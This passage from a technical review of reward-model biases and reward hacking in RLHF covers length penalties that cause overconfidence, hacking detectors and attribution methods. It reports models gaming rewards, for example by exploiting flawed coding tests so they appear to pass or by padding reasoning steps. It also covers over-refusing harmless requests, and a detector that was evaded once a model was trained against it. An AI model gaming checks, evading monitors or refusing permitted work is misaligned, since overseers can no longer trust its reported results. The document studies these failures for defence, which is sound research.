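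The next step deals with everything else that varies. The program takes two answers, either from the original data or from the rewritten pairs, and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the pair gets a tie label. The developers also discard new pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles confidently and correctly. If Δ is the difference between the two scores in a pair, the loss is

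$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac12\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The second sum is lowest when the two scores in each tied pair are equal.

In the constructed case, suppose we attach the flattering correct answer about tomatoes and the plain wrong one to a question about train times. Neither answers the new question correctly, so their scores differ only by $b$, the credit for flattery. If the pair is labeled a tie, $b$ must be 0. The original pairs require $a+b=2$, so $a=2$ and correctness gets its full 2 points.

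That works because the reward model in the example gives flattery the same weight everywhere. A more flexible model could fit both kinds of pair by ignoring flattery in irrelevant answers and still rewarding it in relevant ones. The rewritten pairs help prevent this if the rewriting doesn't itself add flattery or length. Srivastava and colleagues also prove that the number of examples needed grows only slowly with the number of spurious features. But the proof assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that spurious features don't change when a real quality does. Length violates the second assumption whenever a more thorough answer is also longer.

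The experiments used UltraFeedback preferences, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter. The main competitor, RRM, adds comparisons with answers taken from other questions. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for Bradley–Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B.

| Training | All | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
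| Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Crome's lead over RRM comes mostly from safety. Part of that lead may come from Gemini's knowledge of harmful content rather than from separating real features from spurious ones. Crome still beat RRM by 2.6 points with Gemma-3-27B as the rewriter, in a version of the reward model that reads both answers together. reWordBench gives more direct evidence. It changes wording, punctuation and other details without changing the meaning, and the two-answer version of Crome beat RRM on 21 of its 23 kinds of change. All the versions trained with tie labels also did better than one trained only on the improved and worsened answers.

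### What the other remedies assume

Yang and colleagues try to separate the features inside the network. Their method, CausalRM, converts the network's representation of a response into two vectors and calculates the score from only the first. Training fits a second output to predict the preference from the other vector, and adjusts the network to make that prediction fail. Other loss terms limit how much information each vector carries and require the two together to reproduce the original representation.

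CausalRM lost only 1.7 points in the test with the planted phrase, while the ordinary model lost 11.4. But its loss function doesn't identify which features are causes. In the constructed case, flattery predicts the label as well as correctness does, so training favors keeping flattery in the first vector just as much. The planted phrase predicted the label less reliably, and limiting the information may have been enough to weaken its influence. InfoRM, an earlier method with the limit but no second vector, lost only 4.0 points.

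Yang and colleagues also report that CausalRM's scores barely changed with length on maths problems, while ordinary reward models gave longer solutions lower scores. This is weak evidence about the effect of length itself, because the comparison pools different problems. Longer solutions tend to belong to harder problems, and Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt.

| Method | Where it gets the distinction | Test | Ordinary model (%) | With the method (%) |
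|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | A language model names the real qualities | RewardBench | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| CausalRM | Preference labels alone | Pairs with the planted phrase | 59.2 | 70.6 |
| SteerRM | Developers name the spurious feature | Hard pairs in RM-Bench | 46.2 | 53.5 |

The tests are too different to rank the methods. SteerRM takes the least compute because it needs no retraining, but it removes only features someone has thought to look for. Crome is the only one of the three that adds comparisons designed to separate features nobody has named.

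### When fixing one bias creates another

Lamparth and colleagues studied what happens to a policy after developers fix a single bias. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model from the Skywork series, and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y)=R(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

They trained models for 600 steps with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers. On TriviaQA, each model also stated how confident it was.

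| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. The run with λ = 0 matched the original model on confidence and TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for cases like this, where developers suppress one spurious feature and the policy exploits another.

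Their explanation is that shorter answers leave out hedging, and that reward models give higher scores to confident answers. Token credit shows how a length penalty discourages hedging. If tokens missing from a coalition are deleted, a penalty with λ = 8 lowers every token's Shapley share by 0.08, whether it is padding or a necessary "probably". A qualification that adds less than that to the reward model's score is no longer worth including.

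The experiment is stronger evidence of harm than of this mechanism. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, 15 of which came from the fall in accuracy, and it isn't obvious why leaving out hedges would lower accuracy. The accuracy figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52. The researchers didn't measure refusals or check whether the reward model favoured confidence in the new policy's answers, and they tested only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

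The same effect may appear in two other studies. Miao and colleagues found in 2025 that policies trained with a length penalty still deteriorated late in training, apparently because they refused too cautiously. In the DPO runs by Shinoda and colleagues, penalising length in GRM's scores cut Gemma's answers from 1,538 to 1,194 characters, while exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 per answer, though a rise that small could easily be chance.

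### Why a fixed test set can't certify a repair

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can guarantee that the repair will help a policy, even if the developers know the true reward of every response in it.

The proof describes each response with three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, the flawed reward model adds all three, and the repaired one adds only confidence and quality. In the test set, the three numbers are independent and each has a standard normal distribution. These assumptions determine everything a developer could calculate from the test set.

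The reference policy's responses can still have a different pattern. Suppose their three numbers have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. For a reward with weights $c$, the best policy under the KL penalty then has mean $\Sigma c/\beta$. Removing the weight on length therefore lowers the average of each feature by its covariance with length, divided by β. With β = 1, four reference policies give four different results:

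| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Name for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | −0.5 | Slightly below 0 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test scores are identical in every row. If better responses tend to be longer under the reference policy, penalising length reduces quality, and the test set contains no information about that.

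"Substitution" here means any change in another spurious feature, in either direction, as long as quality doesn't improve. The third row therefore counts, even though confidence falls and the policy isn't exploiting it more than before. With a covariance of −0.5, confidence would rise instead, as in the GRPO experiment.

The proof also requires that the test responses do not come from the reference policy. If they do, a developer who knows β can reweight them by $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$ to estimate how the trained policy will behave. The estimate is poor when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

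Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences in score. If a repair halves every difference, the reward model ranks the responses in the same order and its accuracy doesn't change, but the policy then behaves as if β had doubled.

Lamparth and colleagues showed the gap by testing a published correction that estimates how scores depend on length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. In the pooled data, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models then favoured shorter answers, and three had a stronger length preference than before the correction. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the correction made the picks slightly worse for two of the five models and slightly better for two. Another published method, which removes a direction associated with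 length from the network's last layer, improved the picks for four of the five.

### Testing the trained policy

The proposed remedy is to train one policy with the original reward model and another with the repaired one, then compare their outputs. For a quicker check, a developer can have each reward model pick the best of many responses. The comparison should cover true quality and the spurious features that the repair did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this information is enough to tell the four results apart, but this is nearly true by definition because they define the results by changes in quality and in those features. In practice, a developer still needs a trustworthy measure of quality.

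They also recommend using at least two different reference policies, reporting how much the spread of scores changed, and trying weaker versions of any repair that lowers quality. If a weaker version helps, the original went too far, but if none does, the repair probably removed something people value. The same comparison works for DPO because it needs only the policies from before and after the change.

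Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on bias mitigation, and none reports enough to establish a clean success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another twelve found that the trained policy improved but didn't report what happened to a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence.

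Even a full comparison can rule out substitution only for the features it includes. It should include sycophancy, which can occur in short answers as well as long ones. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour agreement, although in the GRPO experiment the rate at which the model gave in to objections did not change reliably.

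## What does token credit change about reward hacking?

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Dividing a score among tokens doesn't prevent this if every response keeps the same total reward, because responses that exploit the reward model's errors still receive as much reward as before. The policy may also learn to produce them sooner. A division that changes the totals can remove exploits but can also add new ones. Token and feature scores can help people find hacking, although a high score often doesn't identify a cause.

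### When the totals stay the same

In the tomato example, flattery raises the score because the reward model mistakenly gives the opener F a point. How much the best policy flatters depends only on the difference between total scores. Splitting a response's score equally among its tokens, however many there are, preserves that difference, and so do RED and SCAR. The best policy therefore flatters just as much under all three.

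Better credit assignment can make the policy learn flattery more reliably. With REINFORCE, it takes about 64 responses to distinguish F's average credit of 0.5 from the noise, while PPO with a perfect critic and λ = 0 gives F that credit every time. The average gradient is the same, but less noise lets the developer take larger steps, so the policy needs fewer updates to learn both correct answers and flattery.

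Equal totals don't even guarantee that training moves towards the best policy. In the earlier example, SCAR could give more credit to a friendly sign-off than to a more valuable explanation, because the explanation shared its points with the answer. Spurious features such as flattery often add to the score wherever they appear, so this bias may favour them over text that is valuable only in context.

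### When the totals change

Mathematics provides the clearest example of a credit division that changes the best policy. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. If the total reward is the sum of these scores, a policy can raise it by writing more steps, and high-scoring steps can make up for a wrong one. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a training run in which a model learned to write only "thinking" steps and never solve the problem. The paper's remedy, PURE, transforms the step rewards so that they add up to the lowest step score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says this change suppresses reward hacking.

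Some constructed scores show what the change does:

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Solution with one mistake | 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Six steps of general musing | 0.7 each | 4.2 | 0.7 |

When a response's score is the sum of its token scores, musing scores higher than a correct solution. When it is the minimum, the correct solution scores higher, and extra musing doesn't raise the score. But musing still scores higher than an honest attempt with a mistake, so training can favor musing over trying when the policy can't yet solve the problem.

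### Does denser credit guard against hacking?

Cao and colleagues cite a plot from their film-review experiment as evidence that SCAR's improvements are "genuine." It shows average reward during training against the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. SCAR earned more reward than ordinary PPO at the same divergence. However, the reward is the sentiment classifier's own score, which a hacking policy would also raise.

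At any given distance from the reference policy, the highest-scoring policy multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, and it exploits every error in $R$. The table compares that policy with an equally distant one that flatters no more than the reference policy does, using the four tomato responses and β = 2.

| Policy | Right answers | Flattery | KL divergence | Reward model's score | Judge's score |
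|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward-model score | 88% | 62% | 0.36 | 4.15 | 3.52 |
| No added flattery | 90% | 50% | 0.36 | 4.08 | 3.58 |

The flattering policy would look better on a plot like SCAR's, although the judge would score it lower. Staying close to the reference policy makes gibberish less likely, but a policy can flatter more while barely moving away from the reference. Raising flattery from 50% to 62% accounts for only 0.03 of the divergence.

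A better test would plot an independent measure of quality on the vertical axis. Yoon and colleagues came closer with ConfPO, although their measure relied on language-model judges. No outside judge rated SCAR's film reviews, but one compared the summaries and preferred SCAR's by much less than the reward scores implied.

Chen and colleagues make a theoretical case for finer credit. If the critic's estimates are small compared with the final score, every token's advantage is roughly that score, so training pushes all the tokens in a response in the same direction. They argue that a few tokens with a disproportionate influence on the reward model can then dominate training. But an accurate split of the score would give those tokens the most credit, rather than the same credit as the others. So if the reward model overvalues a phrase, finer credit directs more of the update to it.

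*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, lists fine-grained credit assignment among the defences against hacking. Its main example is the work of Wu and colleagues, who had people mark errors in the text. Those marks added information about what people wanted. Splitting an existing score among tokens adds no such information, so the evidence for marking errors doesn't apply to it.

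Scores for intermediate steps add information, but a policy can exploit them too. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition mathematics in two runs, each using only the scores from a different process reward model. In both runs the scores rose close to the maximum, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. The problems were hard for a model of that size, so accuracy might have stayed low under any reward, but then the step scores should have stayed low too.

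The two runs failed in different ways. In one, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Rephrasing them without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in score, so that much apparently came from style. In the other, the reward was the lowest step score, which removed the incentive to pad. The policy ended up writing a single introductory sentence with no mathematics in it, which scored well because it contained no error.

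A check before training would probably have missed the problem with style. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions, the scores hardly changed. However, for the reward model that later favoured style, they ran this check on a larger version of the model.

### Reconstructing the reward

Someone who suspects hacking may have the trained policy but not the reward model behind it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, reconstruct a reward from the policy's behaviour. Like DPO, their method infers a response's reward from how much likelier training made it. They train a separate network to pick out one response by the trained policy from a set that also contains four responses by the original model. If $R_i$ is the network's score for response $i$, the probability of picking it is

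$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}}.$$

A network that does this perfectly has learned the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt.

The next step splits the reconstructed reward into features. A sparse autoencoder extracts these from the network's last internal state. The final layer is linear, so the score is approximately a sum of feature contributions, $\sum_i \omega_i f_i + c$, where $f_i$ is a feature's activity and $\omega_i$ its fixed weight. To find the features behind hacking, the researchers take a set of known hacked responses and calculate how unusual each feature's average contribution is:

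$$H_i=\frac{\text{average on hacked responses}-\text{usual average}}{\text{usual standard deviation}}.$$

They flag features that raise the reward on hacked responses and have an $H_i$ above 2. For example, they would flag a feature that contributes 0.5 on hacked responses if it usually contributes 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

To test the reconstruction, Beigi and colleagues trained policies on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and real rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, so the 0.89 in the paper's abstract is the best case. They also trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new policies' answers to the original policies' answers between 45.8% and 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

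The next table shows how well the flagged features detect hacked responses. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a hacked response gets a higher detection score than an unhacked one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Kind of hacking | Reward score alone | Simple rule for that kind | IR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial overoptimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excess length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excess caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

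IR3 had an advantage over both baselines because it used labelled examples of the hacking it was meant to detect. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples. The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples, so it can't find a kind of hacking that nobody has noticed. It may also flag harmless features that happen to be common in the examples, such as their topic.

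Like a reward model trained on preferences, the reconstruction can't separate features that always occur together. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same policy, and aim only to find one that accounts for the change in behaviour.

Their best evidence comes from training the policy further with the flagged part of the reward subtracted. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. InfoRM, the best of the other methods on this measure, reduced harmless refusals only to 14.5%. The flagged features as a group therefore probably encouraged the excess caution. A control that subtracted the same number of randomly chosen features would have made the case stronger.

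### Scoring single tokens

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, score reward hacking token by token. They used an open 20-billion-parameter model and programming tasks whose tests had known flaws, so a program could appear to pass without solving the problem. The original model exploited these flaws in 5 of 1,995 responses. A rule-based check flagged 970 responses from a publicly released version that other researchers had retrained on such tasks with reinforcement learning.

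The researchers trained the detector on the original model's internal activity, without using the retrained model's weights, internal activity or responses. Claude Sonnet 5, another language model, wrote about 1,000 sample solutions. Some used an exploit, some considered one and rejected it, and others never mentioned one. The researchers fed these texts through the original model and recorded its internal activity. They then trained a small network to compress the activity up to each token into 128 numbers, from which it could predict the next set. A second training objective made the first of these numbers, $z_{t,0}$, indicate hacking, so each token gets a score of $\sigma(z_{t,0})$.

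To test the detector on the retrained model, the researchers needed correct labels for individual tokens. They first used fixed rules to determine whether each final answer contained an exploit. If it did, Claude marked the reasoning passages where the model committed to the exploit, and further rules were used to mark the exploit code. The researchers counted all these tokens as hacking, left out passages where the model only considered an exploit, and counted nearly everything else as non-hacking.

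The detector reached an AUROC of 0.995 on about 900,000 tokens. When a response counted as hacked if at least 20 of its tokens scored above 0.7, the detector caught all 278 hacked responses and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 275. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about an exploit, including one that stopped before giving an answer. Two simpler detectors trained on the same data did worse, one a *linear probe*, which scores a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, and the other based on the average difference between hacking and non-hacking activity.

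These results come from one modest update to one model, and the researchers knew the exploits in advance. The people who wrote the instructions for the sample solutions had already read some of the retrained model's responses. Leaving out the ambiguous passages made the token test easier. Claude wrote the training examples and marked the reasoning in the test responses, so the detector may partly reflect how Claude classifies hacking.

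A token's detection score also differs from its credit. The score shows where the policy writes an exploit, which may come well after the choice that led to it. In a related analysis, the model's internal activity began to resemble hacking, on average, before the first token labelled as hacking.

The detector can still be useful for assigning credit. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty on flagged tokens and withheld the reward for passing the tests from heavily flagged responses. This changes the total rewards, so it can remove the incentive to hack. Hacking stayed near zero in all three runs, even when training lasted twice as long as before, and the models solved more new problems without hacking than those trained without the detector. The linear probe worked about as well, so better detection brought no measurable benefit in training.

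Whether the detector keeps working depends on how the penalty is applied. When the researchers trained the model directly to lower its detection score, the detector eventually stopped flagging known examples of hacking. It still caught nearly all of them when the researchers used the reward penalty instead. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al.) reports that rewarding only the final output can also change the reasoning text that comes before it.

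### Does a high attribution score identify a cause?

A high attribution score alone doesn't show that a feature causes anything. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested this inside two reward models. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the values in its last internal state. That state is the sum of what each part of the network added, so each part's contribution to the score is easy to calculate. To measure a part's causal effect, Nadaf replaced its activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one and recorded the change in score.

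The two measures did not agree, with an average rank correlation across 64 parts of −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in the other. In one comparison, the last layers contributed most, but replacing their activity had almost no effect. Replacing activity in the first layers had the largest effect. Nadaf suggests that other parts can compensate for changes late in the network, while everything later depends on the early layers.

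The averages come from only three response pairs per reward model. Replacing the first layers' activity is also nearly the same as swapping the text, so a large effect there doesn't show where the model computes its score. Although the test concerned parts of a network rather than tokens, a token's Shapley share can likewise differ from the effect of deleting the token.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's scores by editing the responses. Its system reads two responses and describes the trait that led the reward model to score one higher, such as a friendlier tone. Another language model then adds that trait to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. The researchers used explanations that passed both tests as preferred examples in DPO training, and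 others as rejected examples.

After this training, 38% to 48% of the explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35% to 38% of the time, and those from an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of traits passed 19% to 23%. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, about 25% would pass. In 82% to 92% of cases, the trained system's explanations correctly predicted which response the reward model preferred, so an explanation can predict a reward model's choice well and still name a trait that fails the causal test. Some failures may also come from clumsy edits.

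Passing both tests shows that a trait affects the score, but not that it explains what a trained policy does. Showing that takes a different intervention, such as changing the reward and retraining, as Beigi and colleagues did, or changing the policy's internal activity as it writes. Whenever their detector's score was high, Ustaomeroglu and Qu shifted the activity in the direction that lowered it. Detected exploits fell from 24 in 64 responses to none. The model still solved the twelve problems it had solved honestly before, plus two more, but it left more problems unanswered. At stronger settings, some answers still returned fixed outputs instead of solving the problem, a form of cheating that the detector had not learned to recognise.

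He and colleagues also used their explanations to repair reward models. From 50 response pairs, they identified six suspicious traits, including padding, overly assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. They added these traits to rejected responses and trained the reward models further on the resulting pairs. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests how well reward models resist such tricks.

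| Reward model | Before (%) | Ordinary data (%) | Added traits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork V2 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 70% of the improvement. The added traits always appeared in the rejected response, so the reward model may learn to penalise them instead of ignoring them. That could do harm when a trait is useful, as a precise statement of uncertainty often is. He and colleagues did not train a policy on the repaired reward models, so they could not check for reward bias substitution.
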